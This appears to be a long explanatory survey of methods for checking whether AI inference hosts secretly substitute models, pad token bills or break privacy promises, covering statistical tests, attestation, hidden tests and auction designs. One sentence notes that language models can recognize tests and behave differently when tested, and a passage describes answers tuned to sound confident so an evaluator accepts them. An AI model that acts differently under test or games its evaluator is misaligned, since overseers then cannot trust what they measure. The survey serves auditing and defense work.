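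An endpoint can fail a test even if the provider hasn't substituted another model. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and one was as far from the real Llama 3 8B as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. But its answers were also less varied than the trusted copy's, which a lower temperature or the reuse of stored answers could explain. A large distance also doesn't always mean worse service. Distance accounted for only about 39% of the variation in how much endpoints differed in accuracy on a coding test.

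### Evading the comparison

A dishonest host can avoid detection by replacing only some answers. When Cai and colleagues took 20% of answers from an 8-bit copy of a large Llama model and the rest from the original, the test flagged the mixture about 5% of the time, which is also its false-alarm rate. With smaller models, it detected the 8-bit copy less than 20% of the time even when the copy wrote every answer. Gao and colleagues, by contrast, found that the test worked well against 8-bit copies.

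Other text-based checks did worse. Classifiers trained to tell 8-bit copies from the originals were right about half the time, no better than guessing. Asking a model for its name can reveal its family but not its size or quantization, and a host can add a hidden instruction telling the model to give another name.

Repeated requests are also easy to recognize, so Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, send each prompt to the host only once and take the prompts from real conversations with ChatGPT. A trusted local copy of the model answers each prompt 100 times. The test scores every answer by how unusual its words are for the local copy, then ranks the host's answer among the 100 local ones.

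If the host serves the same model, its answer is equally likely to land at any rank. With 100 prompts, about ten answers should land in each tenth of the ranking. If 25 land in the most unusual tenth, another model is probably writing some of them. A standard statistical test, Cramér–von Mises, measures how far the ranks depart from an even spread.

The test takes 100 requests to the host and 10,000 answers generated locally. Zhu and colleagues varied the share of substituted answers from zero to 100% and averaged the detection rates. For three small models, the averages were 39–64% when the substitutes were 4-bit copies, but only 5–13% when they were 8-bit copies. A test that couldn't tell the copies from the originals would score about 5%. They haven't tried the test against a host that knows how it works.

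The older distance test also raised a false alarm, flagging Hugging Face's endpoint for Mistral 7B every time because the endpoint left out the space at the start of each answer. Once the researchers restored the space, the test flagged the endpoint only 21% of the time.

The strongest evidence from software is the probability the model assigned to each token, which changes noticeably with small changes to the weights. Hosts can withhold these probabilities, and several major hosts did in March 2025. An aggregator could list only hosts that provide them, but a host might then send genuine probabilities only for requests that look like tests.

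### How many answers an accuracy comparison needs

Many customers would rather know whether a host gives correct answers than whether its text is statistically identical. The usual test is to run a benchmark on two hosts and compare the scores, but benchmarks are often too small for a reliable comparison.

If the hosts' true accuracies are $p_1$ and $p_2$, the number of answers needed from each is approximately

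$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2\;\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}.$$

Telling 80% accuracy from 75% takes about 1,090 answers from each host, with a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The calculation is (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.16 + 0.1875) / 0.0025, where 1.96 corresponds to the false-alarm rate and 0.84 to the chance of detection.

A single run of GPQA Diamond's 198 questions on each host would detect that 5-point difference only about 22% of the time. The operator can ask all the questions six times, which is reasonable here because the test compares two copies of one model on the same questions and isn't meant to predict how the model would do on new ones. At 10,000 tokens per answer, 1,090 answers cost about $2 at the earlier illustrative price of 20 cents per million tokens, or $109 for an expensive model at $10 per million.

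Small differences are much harder to detect. Telling 80% accuracy from 79% takes about 25,600 answers per host. In Cai and colleagues' tests, the original Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on the exam questions in MMLU and its 8-bit copy scored 77.8%. An accuracy test is therefore a poor way to catch that kind of substitution, but it's better at finding faults large enough for customers to care about.

### Allowing for honest differences between hosts

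Honest hosts run the same model with different temperatures, repetition penalties and system prompts, usually without documenting them. A test that ignores these differences will wrongly flag honest hosts, but allowing for them may let dishonest hosts pass.

Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, deal with this by looking for individual answers that seem out of place. They run the claimed model on their own machine and feed it each answer from the host, token by token. At each token $t$ they record how surprising the token was to the model ($s_t$), how surprising the next token should be on average ($H_t$), and the variance of that surprise ($\sigma_t^2$). The score of an answer is

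$$z = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}}.$$

An honest host's settings tend to shift all the scores together. The test therefore finds the temperature at which the scores average zero and uses it for the whole batch. It then counts the answers that still score above 3. The limit on this count comes from running the model locally under 16 to 19 honest combinations of settings and taking the least favorable.

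For short answers from the model Qwen3.8-27B, the limit was 7 odd-looking answers out of 200. If a host secretly sends 10% of its requests to another model, about 20 of the 200 answers are substituted, and roughly 8 of those must look odd to exceed the limit. Detection rates depended heavily on the substitute model.

| Model behind 10% of the answers | Detected, short answers | Detected, long answers |
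|---|---|---|
| Previous release, hosted by another company | 33% | 69% |
| Previous release, hosted by its developer | 42% | 0% |
| Smaller model of the same family | 83% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |

The test costs less than 16 cents in fees and takes two to eight minutes on one graphics processor (GPU). It raised false alarms at most 6.9% of the time on 26 OpenRouter endpoints that looked honest from their documentation and a short check. When Mei and colleagues set the limits of the two older tests with the same allowance for honest settings, neither could detect 10% substitution.

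The test has to allow for what honest hosts actually do. When Mei and colleagues left out settings that discourage repetition, the test flagged the Qwen developer's own endpoint 27% of the time. It also flagged an endpoint that openly adds its own instructions, in 79% of tests with short answers and 99% of tests with long ones.

These results also suggest that hosts rarely made crude substitutions for these two models, at least on the requests that the researchers sent. If any of the 26 endpoints had sent a quarter of its requests to DeepSeek's model, the test would almost certainly have flagged it, though it could have missed subtler substitutions.

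Mei and colleagues could run both models on one GPU, but many popular models are much larger. Moonshot's guide for Kimi K2 specifies at least 16 GPUs for one standard configuration. In *Ventor-QTest* (2026), Wu, Ying and colleagues at the Chinese company Tencent avoid the need for this hardware by using the developer's own service as the trusted copy. For each of 12 fixed texts, they get the developer's probabilities for the next token. They then ask another host for the next token many times and compare how often each token appears with the developer's probabilities.

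Suppose the developer's model would continue a text with one of three words 70%, 20% and 10% of the time, and the host's frequencies are 50%, 35% and 15%. The usual measure of the gap, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is

$$0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.7} + 0.35\ln\frac{0.35}{0.2} + 0.15\ln\frac{0.15}{0.1} \approx 0.09.$$

Wu and colleagues correct this figure for chance and average it over the 12 texts. The average was about zero for the developer's own DeepSeek endpoint and between 0.12 and 0.57 for six other hosts' endpoints. All six differed significantly from the developer's, and testing each took only 600 one-token requests.

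When every outside host fails, the test can't help an operator choose which one to remove. Wu and colleagues say that text alone can't show whether a host changed the weights, quantization or settings, or whether any change was deliberate. The size of the gap had little relation to accuracy on GPQA Diamond.

A second part of their test looks for occasional large deviations in 20 long answers from each host. DigitalOcean, which had the largest, passed 82.6% of the programming tasks that needed the least output but only 13.6% of those that needed the most. A fault may have contributed to this drop, since long tasks give it more chances to do damage. But long tasks are probably harder for every host, and the researchers ran the two tests at different times. An operator whose customers run agents should still include some long tasks in its tests, because short questions would miss a fault that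 appears only occasionally.

### Moonshot's verifier

A developer knows how its own model should behave, so it can write tests for the faults that hosts commonly introduce. Moonshot did this after users of its Kimi models reported strange benchmark scores. According to Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, many of the problems came from wrong settings, but further tests found widespread differences between hosts and Moonshot's own service.

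The verifier first checks that the host enforces the required settings, such as a temperature of 1.0. Hosts that fail don't go on to the benchmarks. A five-minute test of reading text in images finds basic faults in image processing, and a second image test uses more varied pictures. Mathematics problems with very long answers reveal memory faults and damage from quantization that don't show up in short answers. The remaining tests cover tool calls and programming, though Moonshot hasn't published the programming test.

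The tool-call test checks whether the host's copy calls a tool on the same requests as the official model, and whether the calls are well formed. Suppose the official model calls a tool on 50 of 100 requests, and a host's copy also makes 50 calls, but only 45 are on the same requests. The copy's precision (the share of its calls that match official ones) and recall (the share of official calls that it matched) are both 90%, so its F1 score, which combines them, is also 90%. Dropped calls would lower a host's score on this test, but OpenRouter's format checks miss them.

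The full set of tests takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each. Moonshot doesn't report a false-alarm rate or how often the verifier catches a given fault. It lets hosts test new models before release and works with inference engine developers to fix faults in the engines themselves. This helps an honest host with a broken parser more than a penalty would.

Faults in the engines that run models can look like cheating. Microsoft's Azure scored 80% on a mathematics test with gpt-oss-120b, while the best hosts scored 93.3%. Willison (2025), in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, quotes a Microsoft employee who attributed the low score to an old version of the vLLM engine that ignored customers' requests for more reasoning. After Microsoft fixed the problem, Azure also scored 93.3%.

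A dishonest host can defeat Moonshot's published tests by recognizing the questions. Moonshot also competes with the hosts in its public ranking, because it sells access to Kimi itself. An operator that relies on the ranking can reduce both problems by running the verifier on its own, with new questions of the same kinds.

### Attestation by secure hardware

Attestation replaces statistical evidence with a signed certificate from the machine. Some recent processors can run a program in a protected area that the machine's owner can't read or alter from outside. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes how a host can use this.

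1. The host publishes its source code, along with a fingerprint, a short code calculated from the finished program.
2. The protected machine loads the program, and the hardware signs a certificate that contains the fingerprint of what is running.
3. The customer's software checks the signature and compares the fingerprints before sending anything.
4. It encrypts the request so that only the program inside the protected machine can read it.

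The certificate must also cover the model's weights to rule out substitution. It then applies to every request, including those that don't look like tests, and a host can't mix in answers from another model without changing the attested program. But a faulty parser will still produce the same bad tool calls on a protected machine.

The slowdown is modest. With a small Llama model on one GPU, Cai and colleagues measured a 15% drop in throughput for a single request, but less than 3% when the machine handled 64 requests at once. The wait for the first token rose by 9–16%. The larger obstacle is that the host must buy suitable hardware, publish its code and agree to take part.

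Attestation works only if the host uses the protection and somebody checks it. An attacker stole customers' text from Phala, a host that specializes in such machines. Miller reports that the breached server was running in a bypass mode meant for developers. At another host, NEAR AI, the hardware worked, but an attacker ran malicious code through a flaw in the attested software.

Checking this software takes skill. Volunteer reviewers had noticed months earlier that some of NEAR AI's controls required no password, but they missed the two steps the attacker used. Four volunteer reviews, including one by Miller, missed a weakness in the encryption of another service, Venice. Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software these companies build on. These were privacy failures, not model substitutions, but a host that wanted to swap models could look for similar gaps.

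### Is service better under test than for customers?

Without attestation, all of these tests show only how the host handled the tester's own requests. Wu and colleagues describe the simplest way to exploit this, in which the host keeps a list of known test questions, sends matching requests to the genuine model, and sends everything else to a cheaper one. This is cloaking applied to models instead of web pages. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), an audit of unofficial resellers, similarly doesn't treat passing the distance test as proof of faithful service.

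No host is known to have detected a router's tests and performed better only during them, but this kind of cheating has worked elsewhere. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars recognized emissions tests and reduced pollution only then. Researchers had become suspicious after measuring the exhaust on ordinary roads. Language models can often recognize tests themselves, so a model may behave differently when tested even if nobody intended it to.

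### Hiding tests in ordinary traffic

A hidden test must resemble customers' requests in its pattern of requests as well as its wording. Ten copies of one prompt stand out, as does a long series of requests for one-token replies, or an account that sends 200 unrelated questions at three in the morning and then stops. The distance test and Wu and colleagues' test are therefore easy to recognize, while the tests that send each natural prompt only once are harder to spot.

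An aggregator has an advantage in testing hosts because it already sends them a mix of requests from many customers. It can scatter its tests among those requests over several days, using the usual lengths and settings. If the customer has agreed, it can also send a copy of a real request to a second host and compare the answers. Copying 1% of requests adds about 1% to the bill.

Unannounced accounts serve the same purpose when a host can see who is sending requests. The router's operator opens an account with the host under a name the host won't connect with the router, and uses it as an ordinary customer would. It then sends the same kinds of requests at the same times from this account and from its known one.

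Suppose 90% of 1,000 answers to the known account are correct, compared with 82% of 1,000 answers to the unannounced one. Chance would almost never produce a gap that large. The operator should still check whether the accounts have different service levels or reach different data centers, since a host may openly give large customers faster machines. If the gap remains after the operator matches these conditions, it is strong evidence of special treatment.

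### Assigning requests at random

Customers' own results show what service they get, but hosts attract different customers, which distorts comparisons between hosts. The operator can remove this distortion by taking a small share of the requests that several hosts could handle and assigning each request to one of those hosts at random, so that each host gets a similar mix.

The aggregator can then compare how often customers retry a request, abandon a conversation or get a failed tool call. To tell a 4% retry rate from a 3% one with the same error rates as before, it needs about 5,300 requests per host, which a busy aggregator can collect quickly. The host can't treat the test requests differently because they come from real customers.

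OpenRouter's weighted draws already contain some of this randomness. In the earlier example of the old price rule, the three hosts got 64%, 29% and 7% of the traffic. An analyst can correct for these unequal odds by weighting each request by 1 divided by its host's chance of getting it, so a request that went to the $3 host counts about 14 times. This works only if the operator has recorded the odds for every draw. The analysis should also compare whole conversations, since later messages usually go to the same host as the first.

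Customers won't retry a wrong answer that they believe, so the operator still needs some expert-checked answers.

### Looking for signs in existing records

An operator can also compare each host's test scores with later customer outcomes, such as how often customers retry requests. Suppose hosts that score 90 on a test usually have a retry rate of 3%, and hosts that score 75 have a rate of 5%. A host that scores 90 but has a retry rate of 5% is worth investigating. It may be treating tests differently from customer requests, or its customers may send harder requests.

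The operator can also collect a score for three months before using it to route requests, to learn how the score relates to retries when hosts have little reason to game it. If a host's score jumps as soon as routing depends on it, but its retry rate doesn't improve, the host may have improved only its test results. An update to the host's engine could produce the same pattern if it fixed a fault that few customers encounter.

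Scores bunched just above a cutoff are another warning sign. Economists look for similar bunching in tax returns, where people report incomes just below the point where a higher rate begins. OpenRouter's 95% uptime threshold is a good place to check for bunching.

Suppose 14 endpoints have uptimes between 95.0% and 95.5%, but only 3 are between 94.5% and 95.0%. If each endpoint were equally likely to fall on either side of 95%, at least 14 of the 17 would be above it only about 0.6% of the time. Hosts are probably responding to the 95% cutoff. They may be reporting their own failures as customer errors, or they may have done what the operator wanted by setting an alarm at 95% and sending an engineer whenever it rang.

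The operator can tell these apart by checking a sample of the rejected requests at the 14 endpoints. Bunching helps the operator decide where to look, but it requires many endpoints and a fixed, known cutoff. Hosts can't easily aim for a cutoff that moves with their rivals' results.

### The fake credentials in two million prompts

The largest known hidden test of AI hosts examined privacy rather than quality. Some hosts promise zero data retention, meaning they don't keep prompts or answers after processing them. Customers can tell a router to use only these hosts, so the promise brings in traffic. A host can make this promise for free, and customers normally can't see whether the host honors it.

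*Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) describes a check by a team at the security company Dragos. The check ran from July to November 2026 (Cornelißen, 2026, *Dragos*). The team sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services and put unique bait in each one. The bait included a web address and fake keys to an empty Amazon cloud account (*Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter*, 2026). If anyone used a key, the team could tell which prompt it had come from.

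The team found that attackers had broken into at least three hosts. None of the three knew until Dragos told them, although the earliest break-in dated from mid-July. Some middlemen were also reading prompts or passing them to companies that should not have received them, even when the prompts were marked for zero retention.

OpenRouter responded on November 22 in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026), announcing that it had removed three hosts and withdrawn the zero-retention label from 125 endpoints, some only as a precaution. It had also notified customers who might be affected. Endpoints that lost the label must pass validation to get it back. OpenRouter is adapting the method for regular use and checking whether hosts forward requests to other companies. The findings showed no breach of OpenRouter itself.

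OpenRouter had not named the three hosts by December 1. Miller, citing a post on X, says Phala was apparently one of them and notes that OpenRouter had supplied most of Phala's traffic until November 11. A small host can therefore lose most of its business when a router removes it.

The study shows that routers had been directing privacy-conscious customers to some hosts based on promises that nobody had tested. It doesn't prove that a host gamed the router. A host that suffered a break-in may have intended to follow its privacy policy. Forwarding prompts to another company is harder to excuse, but it could result from a careless setup. Proving gaming would require evidence that a host declared zero retention while knowing the claim was false.

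It also shows that a large hidden test is affordable. At 20 cents per million tokens, two million prompts would cost about $200 if each prompt and its answer used 500 tokens in total. An automatic scanner might open a web address in a prompt without anyone reading it, but a login with a fake key is hard to explain innocently. The method misses anyone who reads or stores prompts without using the bait, so a host that passes may still be breaking its promise.

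### Choosing among the methods

| Method | False alarms | What it misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between collections of answers | 1–5% by design, more if honest settings differ | Partial substitution, and many 8-bit copies in some tests | Under $1 per test |
| Ranking one answer per prompt | 5% by design, more if honest settings differ | Most 8-bit copies | 100 requests and 10,000 local answers |
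| Counting out-of-place answers | At most 6.9% on 26 endpoints | Some substitution by a model's previous release | Under 16 cents and a few GPU minutes |
| Next-token frequencies | Flagged all six outside hosts, for unknown reasons | Hosts that recognize the requests | 600 one-token requests |
| Accuracy on a benchmark | 5% by design | Differences of a few points, unless the test is very large | About 1,090 answers per host for a 5-point gap |
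| Moonshot's verifier | Not published | Hosts that recognize the questions | About 15 hours on 16 GPUs |
| Attestation | Few in principle | Bypass modes and flaws in the attested code | Special hardware and a 3–15% loss of throughput |
| Unannounced accounts | Different service levels can look like cheating | Hosts that identify the account | About 1,000 answers per account for a large gap |
| Random assignment | 5% by design | Errors that customers don't notice | About 5,300 requests per host to tell 3% from 4% |
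| Bunching at a cutoff | Honest effort also causes it | Hosts well above the cutoff | Analysis of existing records |
| Fake credentials | Very few when someone uses a key | People who read prompts but ignore the bait | About $200 in the example |

When an operator tests many hosts, even a test with a low false-alarm rate can flag more honest hosts than dishonest ones. Suppose 4 of 80 hosts substitute models, and a test catches 70% of the dishonest hosts and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones. One round flags about three dishonest hosts and four honest ones. If the operator retests those seven and acts only on a second failure, it catches about two dishonest hosts and usually accuses no honest ones.

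That calculation assumes false alarms are random. But an honest host with an unusual setting will fail every time, as the endpoint that left out a space did. Before penalizing a host that keeps failing, the operator should ask for its settings and repeat the test with the trusted copy set up the same way.

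## Paying candidates so that honest reports are their best choice

An operator can remove dishonest hosts only if it catches them, and Cai and colleagues found that software tests can't reliably detect subtle substitution. An operator can also change how hosts earn money so that cheating loses them money. Rules are called incentive-compatible if candidates do best by reporting truthfully. Economists have designed such rules for auctions since the 1960s, and several research groups have recently adapted them to AI models. Researchers have so far tested the designs below only in simulations and on stored answers.

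### What payment per token rewards

When a host charges per token, its profit on an answer is

$$\text{profit} = p \times (\text{tokens billed}) - c \times (\text{tokens generated}),$$

where $p$ is the price of a token and $c$ is what it costs to generate one. Suppose a host charges $10 per million output tokens and spends $7 per million to run the model. The table shows what it earns on a thousand answers that should be 1,000 tokens long.

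| What the host does | Customers pay | Host earns |
|---|---|---|
| Serves the right model and bills correctly | $10 | $3.00 |
| Bills 1,100 tokens for each answer | $11 | $4.00 |
| Pads each answer to 1,500 tokens | $15 | $4.50 |
| Swaps in a model that costs $2 per million tokens | $10 | $8.00 |
| Swaps the model and pads the answers | $15 | $12.00 |

Only the risk of losing customers or being caught holds the host back.

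A host can bill falsely even when the customer can read the whole answer. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) points out that the same text can be split into tokens in many ways. The word "Damascus" could be one token or four ("Da", "ma", "s" and "cus"), and the customer can't tell which split the model used. In one setting, a host could overcharge by as much as 11.2% this way. If it also cut its list price by 5%, it would look cheaper than before, but its customers would pay 5.6% more.

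Charging by the character removes this incentive, because "Damascus" has eight letters however the host splits it into tokens. Artola Velasco and colleagues show that no other way of pricing the reported tokens removes it. An aggregator could get a similar result by splitting the visible text with the model's published software and paying for its own count. Neither remedy stops a host from padding answers, and a recount can't cover reasoning that the customer pays for but never sees.

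An outside auditor can check a host's token counts. In *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models*, Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez Rodriguez describe a test in which a trusted third party sends a host one query after another. They prove that the test always eventually detects misreported tokens, whatever pattern the host follows. But the test checks only for misreporting, so it does not address a host that pads its answers and counts the padding correctly.

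### Settling for the second-best service

In *Pay for The Second-Best Service*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025) look for a rule that protects a customer from both padding and substitution. In their model, one customer has $T$ requests and can send each to any of several hosts. Each host has a fixed price per token, but it can secretly bill for extra tokens or run a cheaper model. The customer sees how good each answer is, and the answer's net value is its benefit to the customer minus the bill.

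Suppose host A gives the customer an average net value of 10 cents per request when it is honest, host B gives 7 cents and host C gives 4. The customer announces the following procedure in advance.

1. Send a batch of $B$ test requests to each host and calculate the average net value.
2. Tell the best host, A, what the runner-up achieved (7 cents), and send A most of the remaining requests. After the first $B$ of these, keep checking A's average, and stop if it falls clearly below 7 cents.
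3. Send A another $B$ requests without checking the answers, provided it passed step 2. Send each of the other hosts $B$ unchecked requests too.
4. Send every host a final batch of unchecked requests, whose size depends on its results in step 1.

Cao and colleagues call the last two steps "blind trust". The hosts are free to run their cheapest model and bill for the longest answer allowed, so an unchecked request is a reward. If $u_i$ is the average net value that host $i$ gave in the test, $p_i$ its price and $L$ the maximum length of an answer, the final batch contains about

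$$B\left(3 + \frac{2u_i}{p_i L}\right)$$

requests. Each is worth up to $p_i L$ to the host, so every cent of net value that the host withholds from the average test request costs it two cents later. Padding a test answer by a cent therefore loses money.

In step 2, A has no reason to give more than 7 cents. It can keep the other 3 by padding its answers or using a cheaper model. The design is "approximately incentive compatible" only in the sense that each host has a nearly optimal strategy whatever the others do. That strategy is to be honest in the test, give second-best service in step 2 and cheat freely in the rest.

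Cao and colleagues prove that no approximately incentive-compatible mechanism can guarantee the customer any fixed fraction of the gap between the second-best and the best service. In the example, no such mechanism can guarantee an average of even 7.1 cents. Their own mechanism comes close to 7 cents. Its total shortfall is at most of the order of $T^{1-\varepsilon}\log T + T^{2\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is a setting between 0 and ½, so the shortfall per request shrinks towards zero as $T$ grows.

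They simulated a million requests about network-flow problems, with three hosts that could each choose among three real models. With $\varepsilon = 0.3$, a batch is about 4,000 requests. They gave each host six possible strategies and tried all 216 combinations. The recommended strategy earned the strongest host the most on average. This agrees with the theorem but adds little to it, since a real host could use a strategy that wasn't tested.

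The main practical objection is that, with three useful hosts, at least 48,000 of the million requests would go out unchecked, and few customers would accept that for their legal letters. An operator could probably pay the same rewards in cash instead. The proof also assumes that hosts don't collude, that they know how well each of their models performs, that more expensive models give better value, and that the customer keeps to the announced procedure. Cao and colleagues suggest that an aggregator could run such a scheme because it already has contracts with many hosts.

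### Why a second price makes honest bids best

A fixed price per token also stops customers from benefiting when a host could do their particular task cheaply. *Learning the Cost of Reliable Inference* (Rontogiannis, Artola Velasco and Gomez Rodriguez, 2026) gives an example with two equally good hosts. One charges 6 cents per token and has a cost of 1 cent, while the other charges 7 cents and has a cost of 4. If they competed for the task, the first could win it at 4 cents, because the second would lose money below that.

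A second-price auction reaches this price directly. The host with the lowest bid wins and is paid the second-lowest bid. If both hosts bid their costs, the first wins with a bid of 1 cent and is paid 4 cents. It would still be paid 4 cents if it bid 3, and it would lose a profitable job if it bid 5. If the second host bid half a cent to win, it would be paid 1 cent for work that costs it 4. A host's bid affects whether it wins but not how much it is paid for winning, so it does best by bidding its true cost.

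An auction on price alone would send every request to the lowest bidder, however bad its answers. Rontogiannis and colleagues therefore let the customer set a minimum quality. Their platform grades each answer and excludes a host once it is statistically clear that the host's average grade is below the minimum. It sends most requests to the lowest bidder among the remaining hosts, with an allowance for hosts it knows little about. It also gives rarely used hosts occasional requests at the maximum price, so that both the platform and the host can learn from them.

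They tested this in experiments of 70,000 requests each, using simulated hosts and stored answers from Llama and Qwen models. By the end, at least 96% of requests went to the cheapest host that met the standard.

| | Science questions | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Hosts that met the minimum quality | 2 of 4 | 3 of 9 |
| Payment compared with the winner's cost | 10% higher | 71% higher |
| Payment compared with the winner's list price | 12% lower | 37% higher |
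| Requests before the cheapest qualified host became the most used | About 30,000 | About 10,000 |

On the mathematics questions, customers would have paid less by buying at the list price than through the auction. The next qualified host was much more expensive, and a second-price auction adds that difference to the winner's payment. The percentages also depend on the assumption that every host's list price is 25% above its cost.

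The method needed about 11,000 requests to learn to exclude one model whose accuracy was 3.7 percentage points below the minimum, so it suits a large aggregator better than a small customer. As with Auto Exacto's cutoff, hosts could keep their quality just above the minimum. The analysis doesn't cover this because it treats each host's quality as fixed.

### An auction that pays for accepted answers

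*Error-Aware Reverse Auction Mechanism for Large Language Model Routing* (Chen, Xin and colleagues, 2026) proposes an auction called EA-RAM. The candidates, which the paper calls sellers, include in their bids a prediction of whether their own answers will be good enough.

1. The router announces what a good answer is worth, $V$, and which evaluator will judge the answer.
2. Each seller sees the request and reports its chance of acceptance, $p$, and its cost, $c$.
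3. The router gives each seller the score $Vp - c$, the surplus it expects to create. The highest score wins, or nobody does if no score is above zero.
4. The winner answers the request.
5. If the evaluator accepts the answer, the router pays the winner $V$. Whether or not the evaluator accepts it, the winner owes the runner-up's score as a fee, or nothing if that score is below zero.

Chen and colleagues give an example with five sellers and $V = 20$. The table shows rounded chances, but the surplus is calculated from the exact ones.

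| Seller | Cost | Chance of acceptance | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.0 | 38% | −1.45 |
| 1 | 10.0 | 50% | 0.00 |
| 2 | 12.0 | 73% | 2.62 |
| 3 | 12.8 | 88% | 4.81 |
| 4 | 13.8 | 95% | 5.25 |

If everyone is honest, seller 4 wins and its fee is seller 3's score, 4.81. It receives 15.19 if the evaluator accepts the answer and owes 4.81 if not. Its expected payment is 14.24 and its cost is 13.8, so its expected profit is 0.44, the amount by which its surplus exceeds seller 3's.

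Seller 3 could claim that it is certain to succeed. Its score would rise to 20 − 12.8 = 7.2 and it would win, but its fee would be seller 4's score, 5.25. Its true surplus is still 4.81, so it would expect to lose 0.44 on every such task. Seller 4 gains nothing by changing its bid either, because it wins on the same terms with any score above 4.81 and loses the job with a lower one.

The customer gets answers worth about 19.05 on average, pays 14.24, and keeps 4.81. The 4.81 is the surplus the runner-up could have provided, so the customer again ends up with the second-best result.

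The router pays the full value of a good answer and charges a fee, instead of just paying a fair price for each accepted answer. To see why, suppose seller 4 could secretly use a model that costs 9 and has a 70% chance of acceptance. If the router paid 16 for each accepted answer and charged no fee, the seller would earn an average of 2.2 with the cheap model and 1.4 with the good one. Under EA-RAM, the cheap model brings an average payment of 14, which leaves the seller 0.19 after the cost of 9 and the fee of 4.81. The good model leaves it 0.44, so the seller keeps the good model. A seller that bears the full cost of a bad answer will use a cheaper model only when the saving is worth more than the lost quality. Padding an answer also loses the seller money, because extra tokens raise its cost but not its payment.

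The auction gives sellers a reason to report a chance and a cost that together produce their true score, but either number may still be false. Seller 4 could report a 100% chance and a cost of 14.75, which gives the same score of 5.25. An operator therefore shouldn't show customers the claimed chances as if they were estimates of reliability.

### Persuading the evaluator

Truthful bidding in this auction means predicting the evaluator's verdict correctly, which a seller can do without giving good answers. With $V = 20$, a seller that persuades the evaluator to accept its answers 5 percentage points more often gains 1.0 per task, more than twice the profit seller 4 makes by bidding truthfully.

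Suppose seller 3 learns to write in a more confident tone, and its acceptance rate rises from 88% to 93% although only 88% of its answers are good. Its honest score is now 5.81, so it beats seller 4, the best seller, even though nobody has submitted a false bid. Seller 3 expects a profit of 0.56. The customer's average gain falls from 4.81 to 4.25 because the router pays for bad answers that sounded right.

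Chen and colleagues list this among the limitations of their design. They also prove a limit on the total loss from choosing the wrong seller, which depends on the size of the evaluator's errors and of the sellers' errors in predicting the evaluator. This limit is useful when the errors are small and random. A seller that trains against the evaluator would be trying to make the evaluator's errors larger, so the operator would need to keep comparing accepted answers with expert grades.

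The router must also commit to the evaluator before the bidding. Otherwise the router could reject a good answer, save 20 and still collect the fee, and sellers would have to allow for that in their bids.

An operator that can't afford to evaluate every answer could check a random sample and make each rejection cost the seller more. In the example, it could check one answer in 20 and pay the winner 15.19 for each unchecked answer. Each rejection would then have to cost the seller 400 instead of 20 to keep the same incentive. This makes expert review affordable, but a single unlucky rejection would cost the seller the profit from about 900 tasks.

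### Losses, collusion and repeated play

Honest sellers sometimes lose a lot even when the evaluator checks every answer. Seller 4 makes 1.39 when the evaluator accepts its answer and loses 18.61 when it doesn't, so one rejection wipes out the profit from 13 acceptances. Over 100 tasks, it has about a one in five chance of losing money overall. Chen and colleagues suggest that each seller deposit a reserve that the router can collect from. Large hosts could easily do this, but small hosts and independent tool makers might stay away.

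Dropping the fee for rejected answers would ensure that no seller ever owes money, but it would also let Seller 3 profit from its false claim of certain success. Seller 3 would win, receive 14.75 on 88% of tasks and nothing on the rest, and earn 0.19 per task after costs instead of losing 0.44. The proof of honest bidding doesn't cover a version without negative payments, and this example shows that such a version can reward false reports.

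The proof also assumes that a seller would learn nothing new about its own chances from rivals' bids. In practice, low bids from everyone else may mean that the task is harder than it looks, so the winning seller may be the one that overlooked the difficulty. If learning the runner-up's score would change a seller's estimate by at most $\delta$, the seller can gain at most $V\delta$ by misreporting. With $V = 20$, a shift of 3 percentage points allows a gain of up to 0.6 per task, which is more than seller 4's profit.

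Sellers could earn much more by colluding. If seller 3 stays out, the fee drops from 4.81 to seller 2's score of 2.62, and seller 4's expected profit rises from 0.44 to 2.63. Seller 4 could split the extra 2.19 with seller 3, which earns nothing by competing honestly. A company that owned both sellers wouldn't need an agreement. Routers are vulnerable to collusion because some models have few hosts, and the same companies compete against each other repeatedly.

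Repeated auctions cause other problems. A seller might accept losses for a month to drive out a rival, or bid low to gain experience. Rontogiannis and colleagues analyze repeated bidding and find that a host protects itself best in the worst case by bidding its average cost so far. That worst case includes the possibility that the current request is the last one, so a host that confidently expects millions more may prefer a different strategy.

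EA-RAM also sends every request to every bidder, so five companies would read a legal letter that only one will summarize. The router could ask for bids on broad categories of request instead, but sellers could then no longer judge each request individually, and that judgment is the main reason for asking them.

Chen and colleagues tested EA-RAM on RouterBench, a collection of stored answers from 11 models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 70B. They compared it with five conventional routers on six sets of questions, using a score that averages quality over a range of costs. EA-RAM scored highest on all six. It beat the next best router by about 0.01 on average, with leads ranging from 0.0003 to 0.03. The routers mostly scored between 0.6 and 0.9.

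This experiment used a small neural network in place of each strategic seller to predict from the request whether the seller's model would answer correctly. The results show that separate predictors can route requests about as well as a central one, but not how companies with money at stake would bid. The models are also several generations old.

### Whether agents can predict their own success

Honest bids are useful only if bidders know what they can do. In *MarketBench*, Fradkin and Krishnan (2026) asked six models to predict their chance of solving each of 93 programming tasks and the number of tokens they would need for each. They then compared these predictions with the models' actual results. The last column comes from a simulated auction.

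| Model | Predicted success | Actual success | Predicted tokens | Actual tokens | Auctions won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 92.9% | 80.6% | 1,801 | 55,969 | 84.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.5% | 80.6% | 14,774 | 35,820 | 28.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.8% | 77.4% | 18,333 | 53,085 | 29.3% |
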